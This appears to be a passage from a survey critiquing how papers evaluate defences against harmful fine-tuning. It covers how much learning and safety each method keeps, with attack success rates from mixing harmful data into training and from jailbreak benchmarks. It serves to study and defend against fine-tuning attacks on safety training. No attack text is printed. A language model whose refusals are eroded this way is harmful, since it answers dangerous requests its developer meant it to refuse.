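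The maths task is GSM8K throughout. The score for summaries is ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. Lisa's starting score is an estimate from a run trained on safety data alone. The SaLoRA figures come from Qi, Wang and colleagues, who compared it with ASCENT. The model trained with SaLoRA learned the task, but it was only 1.5 points safer than one trained with plain fine-tuning, a difference of three out of 200 harmful requests. The table leaves out Paraphrase because Eiras and colleagues present their main comparison in charts.

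The verdict on Lisa applies to maths with Llama-2. On the same task with Mistral-7B, Lisa scored higher than plain fine-tuning (28.0% against 24.3%) and gave fewer harmful answers. With the smaller OPT-2.7B, it scored lower than plain fine-tuning (2.4% against 6.6%).

In every row, plain fine-tuning ran at a single learning rate, so none of these results meets the third test, a tuned baseline. Yang and colleagues tried several learning rates, but only to compare AsFT with two rival defences. The learning rate can strongly affect how much safety is lost. Hsu and colleagues mention that when they fine-tuned Llama-3 on Alpaca at a suitable learning rate, ASR rose by only about 3%. Higher rates damaged safety more but also made the model much less useful, so they left the experiment out.

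Only Entesari and Fazlyab report the variation between training runs, using three seeds for each setting. The main tables in the other papers give a single number per setting.

### Tasks with little to learn

The default task for both Lisa and SafeGrad is SST-2, in which the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. With 10% harmful data, plain fine-tuning and all five defences that Yi and colleagues tested scored between 93.35% and 94.38%, a difference of nine of the 872 test sentences. The share of harmful answers ranged from 3.9% for SafeGrad to 51.0% for plain fine-tuning. The accuracies would be much the same if the starting model could already do the task, so they don't prove that SafeGrad leaves the model's ability to learn it intact.

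Many current models can already do the fine-tuning task before they are trained on it. The three chat models that Entesari and Fazlyab used scored 91.5%, 99.5% and 99.5% on SST-2 before any fine-tuning, and 97.3%, 98.0% and 99.5% after plain fine-tuning.

On AG News, which asks for the topic of a news story, plain fine-tuning could appear harmful if compared with the released model. Qwen-3.5-4B scored 100% on 200 test questions as released, 89.0% after extra safety training, and still 89.0% after plain fine-tuning on the task. The acquisition share can't be calculated because plain fine-tuning produced no gain, so the divisor is zero. The released model's score may also be inflated, since an answer counts as correct if it contains the right label anywhere, even alongside wrong ones.

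In Lisa's version of the sentiment task, the model trained only on safety data scored 3.6%. Guessing between two labels should give about 50%, so the model was evidently not answering in the expected form. Plain fine-tuning raised the score to 95.0%, but much of that gain must come from learning to reply with a label at all.

One of Lisa's ablations shows how easily a task like sentiment can hide a failure to learn. Huang and colleagues removed the safety phase and kept only the penalty on moving the weights. On maths, the resulting model scored 4.2% and gave harmful answers 34.0% of the time. The model trained only on safety data had scored almost the same, 4.3% and 33.8%, so the penalty had stopped the model from learning any maths. On sentiment, the same setting scored 86.0% with 32.0% harmful answers, compared with 95.1% and 40.9% for full Lisa in the same sweep, which could pass for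 a good defence with a moderate loss of accuracy.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can have this effect. They report the accuracy of every rival method, which shows that the model trained with elastic weight consolidation also failed to learn the sentiment task. At the default setting, its accuracy was 11.6%, while its harm was 41.8%, the second lowest of the five defences they tested. The model still lost some safety, since its harm had started at about 34%.

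If a model masters a task early, plain fine-tuning can also look more harmful than it needs to be. With 1,000 training examples, a tenth of them harmful, plain fine-tuning reached 95.1% accuracy on the sentiment task and gave harmful answers 44.7% of the time. With 5,000 examples, accuracy was no better at 95.0%, but the rate of harmful answers rose to 51.6%. Lisa's rate with 5,000 examples was 40.2%, which is 11.4 points below the longer plain run but only 4.5 below the shorter one. The smaller dataset also held fewer harmful examples, so this is not a clean control, but it shows that models with the same task score can differ in how harmful they are.

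### Scoring higher than plain fine-tuning

SafeGrad and AsFT both scored higher than plain fine-tuning on maths, which both papers present as a benefit. SafeGrad reached 66.2% against 60.0%, averaged over several proportions of harmful data, and AsFT reached 26.0% against 23.8%. If the models scored well below this before fine-tuning, the methods helped them learn.

If Gemma-3-4B could already solve 75% of the maths problems before training, plain fine-tuning would have lowered its score by 15 points and SafeGrad by about 9. SafeGrad would then have scored higher because it changed the model less. This is a realistic possibility, since the larger Gemma-3-12B started at 90.8% on a sample of the same benchmark in the tests by Qi, Wang and colleagues. Evaluating Gemma-3-4B once before fine-tuning would show whether its score fell.

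SafeGrad's maths result was also less striking when other researchers tested the method. Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-4B on data that was 5% harmful. They found that SafeGrad achieved 92% of the maths gain from plain fine-tuning, with 54% of the increase in harm. This is a respectable result for a defence, and the gain was measured from a known starting score. But the difference in safety between SafeGrad and plain fine-tuning was only 5.5 points, compared with 29 points in the SafeGrad paper's maths results, and the standard deviation between seeds was about 2.5 points for each method.

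### Low harm without learning

Entesari and Fazlyab's maths experiment is the clearest example of the error in these papers, because the task left plenty to learn and they printed the starting score. They gave Qwen-3.5-4B extra training on safe answers, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. These are averages over three seeds:

| Method | Maths score | Harmful answers | Acquisition share | Harmfulness share |
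|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.0% | 35.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 63.3% | 63.7% | 1 | 1 |
| AsFT | 13.8% | 34.8% | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| Safe LoRA | 13.5% | 35.8% | −0.08 | 0.03 |
| Chance constraint | 26.7% | 36.0% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Lisa | 29.0% | 53.2% | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| SafeGrad | 54.2% | 49.5% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SaLoRA | 65.5% | 65.6% | 1.05 | 1.07 |

AsFT produced the fewest harmful answers and Safe LoRA the second fewest, but neither model ended up better at maths than the starting model. Their scores fell by six or seven of the 200 test questions, which is within sampling error. Entesari and Fazlyab also conclude that the two methods keep harm low "only by failing to learn the task". SaLoRA allowed full learning but gave no protection. However, Entesari and Fazlyab tested a version of SaLoRA that removes a safety direction from each training step, which differs from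 the fixed module that Li and colleagues describe.

AsFT penalizes the part of an update that lies outside the alignment direction V, which may explain why it can stop learning altogether. Yang and colleagues support this penalty by showing that harmful updates are almost at right angles to V, with a cosine of about 0.0006. But random updates also have a cosine close to zero, about 0.0085, as expected for unrelated directions among billions of weights. If V counts as a single direction, as it does in that comparison, less than 0.01% of a random update's squared length lies along it, so penalizing the rest is nearly the same as penalizing any change.

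Yang and colleagues tested their choice of direction by penalising movement along V instead, which did not reduce harm. That result fits both explanations, because if updates hardly move along V, penalising that movement will do almost nothing. A better control would penalise random directions that make up the same share of the update as the direction they chose.

The retest also used different settings from the original papers. Yang and colleagues trained with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, while Entesari and Fazlyab used 1 × 10⁻⁵ with the same penalty strength. For Safe LoRA, Entesari and Fazlyab edited every layer whose similarity score fell below 0.5, while Hsu and colleagues had used a threshold of 0.35 for dialogue summaries. A higher threshold edits more layers and removes more of what the model learned. The retest therefore doesn't prove that either method always prevents learning.

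The chance constraint did better than these two but achieved only 21% of the gain from plain fine-tuning. Entesari and Fazlyab argue that developers should instead set an acceptable level of harm first and then ask which method learns most within it. By that standard, their method beats AsFT and Safe LoRA, which stayed at the starting level of harm but learned nothing. It also did much better than Lisa, which learned a similar amount with 17 points more harm.

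The argument is reasonable for a developer with a strict limit on harm, but it leaves out the early-stopping control. Plain fine-tuning stopped at a maths score of about 27% might have been just as safe.

Two further details weaken the claim. The extra safety training had reduced Qwen's maths score from 28.0% to 17.0%, so the protected model's 26.7% only returned it to roughly its original score. That 26.7% also had a standard deviation of 11 points across seeds. In a separate comparison, a model trained with the constraint scored 14.0%, below its starting score and about the same as models trained with the two methods that Entesari and Fazlyab say failed to learn.

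Results on the other two models do not support the claim either. With Llama-3.1-8B, the acquisition share was 0.52. The rate of harmful answers stayed near its starting level, but that level was 78.6%, because the extra safety training had raised it from 55.3% for unclear reasons. Keeping the rate there is weak evidence of preserved safety. With Qwen-3.5-9B, the constrained model scored slightly higher than the plain one, 32.5% against 30.0%, but plain fine-tuning had gained only five points, or ten questions, which is too small a gain to give a reliable acquisition share.

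### Low harm with learning

Safe LoRA's results are very different on dialogue summarization. Hsu and colleagues chose this task because models did poorly on it before training, and they reported the starting score. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 dialogues mixed with 100 harmful examples. Safe LoRA edited only seven layers and kept 95% of the improvement from plain fine-tuning. The model answered 29 of 330 harmful requests, compared with 150 after plain fine-tuning. When they trained on the dialogues alone, Safe LoRA scored slightly higher than plain fine-tuning, and harmful answers fell from 9.7% to 3.9%.

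This is good evidence that the model can learn summarising and stay fairly safe, but weaker evidence for the projection itself. SafeInstr, a replay baseline that added about ten safety examples (a tenth of the number of harmful ones), scored 50.2% and answered 34 harmful requests, five more than Safe LoRA. On Llama-3-8B, SafeInstr was safer, with 8.5% harmful answers against 10.3% for Safe LoRA at almost the same task score. Safe LoRA does have the practical advantage of needing no safety data.

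When the training data were entirely harmful, Hsu and colleagues edited every layer. The edited Llama-2 model had the same attack success rate as the starting model, 3.03%, and scored 6.34 for general usefulness, compared with the starting model's 6.31. The edit seems to have undone the fine-tuning almost completely, which is useful when the data are harmful but not when a customer wants the model to learn from them. On the dialogue task, Hsu and colleagues found that editing more layers tended to lower the summary score.

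ASCENT has the strongest published results of the seven. Llama-3.1-8B trained with ASCENT learned at least as much as it did with plain fine-tuning on every task, and ended safer than the starting model, whose ASR was 24.0%.

| Task | Starting score | Plain fine-tuning: score / ASR | ASCENT: score / ASR | Acquisition share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 28.0 | 45.0 / 34.5 | 45.8 / 9.0 | 1.05 |
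| News topics | 78.6 | 94.0 / 39.0 | 95.0 / 2.5 | 1.06 |
| Maths | 82.4 | 86.0 / 29.0 | 86.6 / 9.5 | 1.17 |
| Science questions | 77.6 | 86.0 / 31.5 | 87.6 / 5.5 | 1.19 |

The shares above 1 mean little by themselves, since ASCENT's lead over plain fine-tuning on maths was three of 500 questions. But a failure to learn can't explain the gap in ASR, because learning was about equal. The gap was between 19.5 and 36.5 points, far more than the spread between seeds in Fraser and colleagues' noisiest setting. Qi, Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on Qwen3-30B, and a second judge model gave nearly the same rates.

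The ASCENT paper also includes controls that the other papers lack. Since ASCENT repeatedly pushes the model toward safer answers, any method with the same access to a safety judge might do as well. The paper tests this by giving two simpler methods the same harmful prompts, the same judge, and safety updates of the same number and size. One control alternated ASCENT's safety updates with ordinary task training. On maths with Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced ASR to 18.0%, compared with 29.0% for plain fine-tuning, but the maths score fell to 79.6%, below its starting level.

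The same control raises a doubt about ASCENT, however. The control is the full method without the formula that shrinks the unsafe parts of the task update. In the experiments λ was 1, and the squares of the 32 component strengths add up to 1. If the components were equally strong, the formula would shrink each unsafe part by about 3%, and even a single dominant component would shrink by half at most. Yet adding the formula raised the maths score by seven points and halved the ASR. Small corrections can add up over many steps, but it is hard to see why shrinking parts of a task update should make the model so much better at the task. The result needs independent replication.

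ASCENT still falls short on the third and fourth tests. The plain baseline used one learning rate, 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, for 80 steps, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs. It also doesn't test for over-refusal. A model whose ASR falls from 24.0% to 2.5% has become more cautious than the version its developer released, and it may now refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The task scores can't rule this out because requests to label news or summarize dialogue rarely sound dangerous.

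## Learning-forgetting curves from ordinary fine-tuning

Most papers that propose safety methods compare a few finished models, each trained at one setting. Researchers who study general abilities, such as coding and common sense, have used ordinary fine-tuning at many settings, which gives a curve of how much models retain against how much they learn. Few of them measured refusals, but their work shows how to compare models that have learned the same amount and how that comparison can go wrong.

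### Moving along a curve and shifting it

Longer training or a higher learning rate usually makes a model learn more and forget more, so the curve of retention against task score for plain fine-tuning slopes downward. A method moves a model along this curve if it trades learning for retention at the same rate as plain fine-tuning. It shifts the curve if the model retains more than it would with plain fine-tuning at the same task score. When the old behaviour is refusal, the size of the shift is the safety gap at equal learning.

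Two models trained with plain fine-tuning can have the same task score but very different retention, because one had a better learning rate or batch size. A fair comparison therefore uses the best retention that plain fine-tuning can reach at that score. Researchers call the line through the best models at each score the Pareto frontier.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

In 2024, Biderman and colleagues plotted learning-forgetting curves for LoRA and for full fine-tuning, which trains all of the original weights, to find out whether LoRA offers a better trade-off. Neither method includes a safety measure, so both count as plain fine-tuning here.

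They trained Llama-2-7B, in its base version without safety training, on code and on maths. For each subject they used a set of questions with answers and a much larger body of raw text. They measured learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and with the GSM8K maths problems. Retention was the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. They tried LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, where a higher rank means larger added matrices. These are some of their models:

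| Training data | Method | Training length | Task score | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code questions | LoRA, rank 16 | 4 epochs | 35.8% | 65.2% |
| Code questions | LoRA, rank 256 | 4 epochs | 49.8% | 63.1% |
| Code questions | Full | 8 epochs | 49.7% | 44.6% |
| Maths questions | LoRA, rank 256 | 2 epochs | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Maths questions | Full | 1 epoch | 60.4% | 59.8% |
| Maths questions | LoRA, rank 256 | 4 epochs | 62.5% | 59.9% |
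| Maths questions | Full | 2 epochs | 64.1% | 59.9% |
| Raw code | LoRA, rank 256 | 20 billion tokens | 22.4% | 61.7% |
| Raw code | Full | 4 billion tokens | 21.8% | 59.9% |
| Raw maths text | LoRA, rank 256 | 20 billion tokens | 20.2% | 61.6% |
| Raw maths text | Full | 20 billion tokens | 29.3% | 61.8% |

On the code questions, rank-256 LoRA shifted the curve a long way, learning as much as full fine-tuning while retaining 18.5 points more. Rank-16 LoRA retained even more, so it would come first in a table of retention alone, but it learned far less.

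On the maths questions, Biderman and colleagues judged that full fine-tuning had the better trade-off. It scored 64.1% with the same retention as LoRA at 62.5%, and no LoRA model scored as high. But the difference is only 21 of 1,319 questions, and at around 60% the LoRA model retained slightly more, so the two curves are nearly the same. Full fine-tuning has a much clearer advantage on raw maths text, scoring nine points higher at almost equal retention.

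The result also depended on the length of training. On a mixed dataset of conversations, maths, science and code, full fine-tuning retained more than any LoRA model after two epochs (66.0% against at most 65.3%) but less than all of them after six.

Restraining training does not always change the trade-off between learning and forgetting. On the code questions, the researchers also tried weight decay and attention dropout, which randomly switches off some of the model's internal connections during training. With either method, models learned and forgot about as much as under full fine-tuning, except that weight decay did worse in long runs.

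The 18.5-point shift on code may overstate LoRA's advantage. Biderman and colleagues tuned the learning rate carefully for both methods, but they judged the settings by task score. For full fine-tuning on code, two other learning rates scored within 10% of the best. If one of them caused less forgetting, the true frontier for full fine-tuning is higher than the curve they drew.

### A penalty with adjustable strength

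Sliwa and colleagues propose LaLoRA in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* to improve LoRA's learning-forgetting curve. The method uses the Laplace approximation, which treats the error on old tasks as a bowl around the starting weights, steep in some directions and shallow in others. Weights can move further in the shallow directions before the model forgets much.

Before fine-tuning, the researchers estimate the steepness Dᵢ for each LoRA weight. They take one batch of examples from each of three datasets that stand in for the model's old abilities, calculate how strongly each weight affects the model's predictions, and square the result. They then train with the elastic weight consolidation penalty on the LoRA weights alone, using Dᵢ as each weight's importance and λ as the penalty's strength.

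They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K at seven penalty strengths, from λ = 1 to λ = 1,000,000. The table gives the average and standard deviation over three seeds for two of these strengths, one chosen to favour retention and the other learning. The uniform penalty sets every Dᵢ to 1, so it restrains all LoRA weights equally. MIGU, a rival method, updates only the weights that produce the largest outputs.

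| Method | Maths score | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 24.8 ± 0.7% | 60.9 ± 0.9% |
| LaLoRA, for retention | 24.0 ± 1.7% | 64.9 ± 0.1% |
| LaLoRA, for learning | 25.3 ± 2.3% | 63.5 ± 0.4% |
| Uniform penalty, for retention | 18.4 ± 3.6% | 65.7 ± 0.0% |
| Uniform penalty, for learning | 24.8 ± 1.4% | 63.3 ± 0.4% |
| MIGU, for retention | 25.3 ± 1.1% | 63.8 ± 0.3% |

LaLoRA shifted the curve relative to this plain LoRA model. At the setting that favours retention, it kept four points more of the old abilities and scored less than a point lower on maths, a difference within the variation between seeds.

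The steepness estimates explain only part of this. With the uniform penalty, the model retained 2.4 points more than plain LoRA at the same maths score, and MIGU did about as well as LaLoRA. The estimates matter more when the penalty is strong. The strong uniform penalty raised retention by 4.8 points but lowered the maths score by 6.4 points. Sliwa and colleagues report that LaLoRA gave the better trade-off at almost every penalty strength.

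Two features of the experiment favour LaLoRA. The three datasets used to estimate steepness are also the three used to measure retention, although estimates from either of two datasets alone still reduced forgetting on all three, which partly answers this concern. The table also includes only one plain LoRA model, and training plain LoRA with a lower learning rate might have given some of the same benefit without a penalty.

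### Reinforcement learning at equal task scores

In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers written by a person or another model. In the kind of reinforcement learning discussed here, the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Researchers call this on-policy training because the current version of the model produces the examples.

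In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, varying the learning rate and other settings for both methods. They then compared the methods' frontiers, the best retention each achieved at a given level of new-task performance. They measured retention on six benchmarks of general ability, none of which tests refusal. The models trained with reinforcement learning improved at the new tasks and lost almost nothing on the old ones, while high task scores under supervised fine-tuning came with substantial forgetting, most of all in maths. Because the comparison is between frontiers, the difference in forgetting can't be explained by reinforcement learning having taught the models less.

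Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that many ways of answering can solve a task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling leaves the two correct ones at 75% and 25%. They prove that this is the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that makes the model always right. A supervised dataset might instead train the model to always give the rarer answer, which is just as correct but further from its old behaviour.

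They then asked whether KL divergence predicts forgetting. For each question x from the new task, they compared the starting model's output probabilities π₀ with the fine-tuned model's probabilities π:

KL = average over x of Σ π₀(y|x) · log[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)], summed over possible answers y

They tested this first on a small network, with about 500 runs for each training method. They trained the network to tell odd from even handwritten digits and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. A simple curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

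In the small network, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose correct labels that kept KL divergence as low as possible. So the benefit comes from the answers the network learns to give, and reinforcement learning is one way of finding good ones.

A low KL divergence does not show that a method works. A KL penalty can move a model along the curve just by keeping it near its starting point, and it shifts the curve only if the model learns more at the same divergence.

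### Later tests of the KL explanation

The finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting has held up better than the explanation for it. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) independently found the same effect in Llama and Qwen models, but they report that the link between forgetting and KL divergence did not always hold. Removing the KL penalty from their reinforcement learning also made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

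Two papers from 2026 give further reasons for doubt. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, larger KL divergence correlated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on a biomedical one. Each correlation rests on only six models. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, the model trained with reinforcement learning retained more than the supervised one despite a larger KL divergence. The same researchers found the two approaches comparable when the models had learned little, and different only at high task scores. A test that stops early could therefore miss a real difference between methods.

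Theory also gives a reason to expect supervised training to cause forgetting. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) represents old and new behaviour as two bell curves. If the training data contain only new behaviour, the best fit gives the old behaviour zero weight, while mixing in old examples prevents this. Reinforcement learning preserves the old behaviour in this model, but that is less surprising because its target includes the old behaviour by design.

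### How much of the shift was poor tuning

The most serious challenge concerns the supervised baseline. Chen, Razin and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate and concluded that it reduced forgetting but could not match the task score of a higher rate. In November 2026, Joshi and colleagues reran four of their comparisons with lower learning rates and smaller batches. Each cell below gives the gain on the new task in percentage points, then the average change on five other tests.

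| New task and model | Supervised, original settings | Supervised, gentler settings | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Following instructions, Llama-3.1-8B | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| General knowledge, Llama-3.2-1B | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Following instructions, Llama-3.2-1B | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

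For the 8B model trained on general knowledge, reinforcement learning had seemed to preserve about 32 points of other abilities. With better settings, the supervised model learned just as much and forgot nothing, so most of the apparent advantage had come from a poor baseline. Some of the advantage was real in other cases, since the 1B model trained on general knowledge still learned more and forgot less with reinforcement learning. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2026) also reports that a smaller learning rate greatly reduces forgetting at a comparable task score.

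This criticism applies less directly to *RL's Razor*, whose sweep already included similarly gentle settings. The two groups' chemistry results still disagree. Shenfeld and colleagues found that high scores came with substantial forgetting in Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Joshi and colleagues raised the 7B model's chemistry score by 34.6 points with an average loss of 1.4 points across nine older abilities. They had trouble reproducing the forgetting reported in a closely related experiment and don't know why.

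At least one shift in the learning-forgetting curve remained after both methods were carefully tuned. Joshi and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the correct answer. They trained on American bar exam questions and chose the best settings for each method that reduced older abilities by at most three points. The self-distilled model gained 18.5 points, compared with 7.3 for the supervised model.

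Replay can produce a much larger shift. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) describes a Mistral model that had mastered one task and then learned another. Plain fine-tuning brought it to 92.4% on the new task but cut its accuracy on the old one from 100% to 5.4%. With replay, it scored 93.8% on the new task and 97.8% on the old one, so it clearly didn't keep its old behaviour by failing to learn. On a separate, stricter test of the old task, it kept 74.0% with replay and 3.7% without. Safety training might not respond to replay in the same way.

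### Why general abilities are a poor guide to safety

Joshi and colleagues are among the few who measured safety on such curves. Their nine older abilities include WildGuardTest, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, and WildJailbreak, which tests whether it resists requests disguised to get around its safety training. Higher scores are better on both. These are their supervised Qwen2.5 models at the settings with the best combined score for learning and retention:

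| Model and new task | Task gain | Average of nine abilities | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, chemistry | +34.6 | 61.9 → 60.5 | 21.5 → 18.0 | 77.2 → 75.1 |
| 7B, bar exam | +23.3 | 61.9 → 51.9 | 21.5 → 10.7 | 77.2 → 65.2 |
| 14B, chemistry | +26.5 | 66.1 → 64.8 | 32.8 → 24.9 | 79.8 → 77.9 |
| 14B, bar exam | +19.9 | 66.1 → 60.8 | 32.8 → 15.2 | 79.8 → 73.5 |

The 14B model trained on chemistry lost about a quarter of its score on WildJailbreak. Its average score fell by only 1.3 points, partly because its coding score rose by eight points. A developer who chose settings by the average could accept a loss of safety without noticing it.

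A method with good general retention can do worse on safety. The self-distilled 14B model learned slightly more chemistry than the supervised one, but its WildJailbreak score fell further, to 19.0. When the new task was bar exam questions, self-distillation scored higher than supervised training did, both on that task and on the two safety tests. Its effect on safety therefore depends on the task, and the average score on general abilities doesn't reliably predict it.

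Measured forgetting also depends on the type of test. At the highest learning rate that Joshi and colleagues tried, average scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests that require a written answer, including the two safety tests, but by only 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. Biderman and colleagues and Sliwa and colleagues measured retention only with multiple-choice tests, on base models that had no safety training to lose. Their curves don't show how much refusal a safety-trained model would keep at the same task score, so LoRA's effect on refusals has to be tested separately.

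## Hyperparameter sweeps of plain fine-tuning

In 2025, Kim and colleagues searched for safer settings for plain fine-tuning. They measured refusals, which most researchers who plot learning-forgetting curves don't do. On direct harmful requests, tuning the settings gave 65% to 84% as much improvement as their own protective method. But the starting model probably scores higher on their usefulness test than nearly every model they trained, so their results don't show how much the tuned models learned.

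### The sweeps

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly and varied three settings:

- The learning rate ran from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the larger model and from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the smaller one.
- The batch size ran from 16 to 256 examples for the larger model.
- Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients from several batches before changing the weights. They tried between 1 and 20 batches.

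They measured ASR on 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. A reply counted as safe if it contained any phrase from a list that included "I cannot" and "illegal" but also "Hello!". This rule is crude, but GPT-4o ranked the main methods in the same order when it judged the replies. They measured usefulness with MT-Bench, a set of general prompts whose answers GPT-4o scores from 1 to 10.

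Lower learning rates, larger batches and more gradient accumulation reduced ASR, and the paper describes the MT-Bench scores as similar. All three changes reduce how far the weights move in an epoch. A lower learning rate shortens each step, and the other two cut the number of steps. With about 14,400 examples in Dolly, an epoch takes 900 steps at a batch size of 16 and 56 at a batch size of 256.

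Kim and colleagues saw that a gentler run might simply learn less, so they gave the slower runs extra epochs, up to 20 in one sweep. This is the right precaution, but extra epochs can't make up for the largest reductions in learning rate. With the AdamW optimizer they used, the learning rate roughly sets how far a weight can move per step, so five epochs at 2 × 10⁻⁸ can move a weight at most about a twentieth as far as one epoch can at 2 × 10⁻⁶.

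### How much tuning achieves

The default plain run used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of eight per processor. The 2023 experiments on harmless data, which first raised the concern, used the same learning rate with a batch size of 128, so this baseline was harsher. The table shows the ASR on direct requests after training on Dolly. The last column shows the drop in ASR from tuning the hyperparameters divided by the drop from the paper's protective method, a moving average of the weights.

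| Model | Plain, default settings | Plain, best settings | Moving average | Share achieved by tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 16.0% | 4.6% | 2.5% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% | 83% |
| Phi-3-3B | 49.0% | 18.3% | 1.5% | 65% |

A paper that compared the moving average only with the default run would have credited it with the whole drop.

Tuning helped less against jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request. For Llama-2, it lowered the jailbreak success rate from 57.5% to 48.9%, compared with 37.3% for the moving average. For Qwen, the tuned run did slightly better than the moving average, at 66.7% against 70.6%. Tuning also lowered scores on harmless prompts from the same jailbreak benchmark, from 80.5% to 74.8% for Llama-2 and from 88.6% to 80.0% for Qwen, which may reflect over-refusal.

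Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA, with no safety measure, brought Llama-2's attack success rate on direct requests to 3.7%, lower than in the best full fine-tuning run. LoRA can thus preserve refusals in addition to general abilities, but Kim and colleagues don't report how well the LoRA model learned the Dolly dataset.

### The missing starting score

MT-Bench is better understood as a second measure of retention than as a stand-in for the customer's task, which is how Kim and colleagues treat it. It measures how well a model follows general instructions, and Llama-2-7B-Chat could already do that before training on Dolly.

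The untuned model's score would make this plain, but the paper gives it only as a line on a chart, without a number. The nearest printed figure comes from Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, who scored the untuned Llama-2-7B-Chat at 5.40 on MT-Bench. For its ASR, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, found 0.19%, or one of 520 AdvBench requests, also by looking for refusal phrases. These are the results for Llama-2 on Dolly, with those two figures in the last row:

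| Model | MT-Bench | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, default settings | 4.46 | 15.96% |
| Plain, best settings | 4.89 | 4.62% |
| Moving average | 4.33 | 2.70% |
| Moving average, stronger | 3.29 | 0% |
| A-GEM (average gradient episodic memory) | 3.81 | 0.58% |
| L2 penalty on weight change | 3.81 | 14.42% |
| Starting model, from other experiments | 5.40 | 0.19% |

If the borrowed figures carry over, the starting model beats every method on both safety and MT-Bench, except that the stronger moving average answered one fewer harmful request. The two MT-Bench set-ups aren't identical. After training on all of Dolly, Guan and colleagues' model scored 3.36, well below Kim and colleagues' 4.46. If Guan and colleagues' judge was stricter and that explains the gap, the starting model would score even higher than its borrowed 5.40 under Kim and colleagues' judge.

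Training on Dolly evidently lowers MT-Bench scores, so a higher score after training may mean that the model learned less. The tuned plain run lies between the default run and the starting model on both measures, as expected if it had simply trained less. The acquisition share doesn't help here. With a starting score of 5.40, the tuned run's share is (4.89 − 5.40) / (4.46 − 5.40) = 0.54, which could be misread as half the learning but only shows that the tuned run's MT-Bench score fell about half as far as the default run's.

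The paper's evidence that tuning improves usefulness is also weak. It reports two different MT-Bench scores for the default Dolly run, 3.88 and 4.46, both with an ASR of 15.96%. The 0.58 gap between them is larger than the tuned run's lead of 0.43. On Alpaca, the tuned run scored lower than the default run (4.67 versus 4.98).

Under the four tests, the verdict on the paper's claim that poor optimization often causes the loss of safety is "cannot be told", because none of the results measure acquisition. The error on held-out Dolly answers would have been an easy way to measure it. The results still raise the standard for other methods. A researcher who also relies on MT-Bench to measure usefulness should have to beat the tuned run's 4.6%, not the default run's 16%.

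### The moving average of weights

The protective method in the same paper keeps a second copy of the weights that follows the first. If θₜ is the weights after training step t, the copy is

averageₜ = η · averageₜ₋₁ + (1 − η) · θₜ

The description of the experiments gives η as 0.1, but a later comparison of settings lists the main Dolly result under 0.25. Kim and colleagues say the average retains safety knowledge from the original model.

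The formula can't do that with these values. *TRACER* (2026), which concerns fine-tuning multimodal models, works out the same kind of average step by step. After t steps, the starting weights count for only ηᵗ of the total. At η = 0.25 this is less than a millionth after ten steps, and training on Dolly takes hundreds. The average would then be almost identical to the latest weights and about as harmful as plain fine-tuning. At η = 0.01 the averaged model and the plain fine-tuned one should be practically the same, yet the paper reports an ASR of 10.19% for the first and 15.96% for the second. Either the variation between runs is large or the code differs from the printed formula.

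The paper also describes the method as using "the original model parameters" during updates. Suppose that each step mixes the starting weights back in, and that one training step moves the model by at most s. A model at distance d from its starting point then moves to a distance of at most

(1 − η) · (d + s)

so it can never get further away than s · (1 − η) / η. At η = 0.25 that is three training steps, too few to learn much from Dolly. Alternatively, training might restart from the average after every step. The method would then be plain fine-tuning with each step shortened by a quarter.

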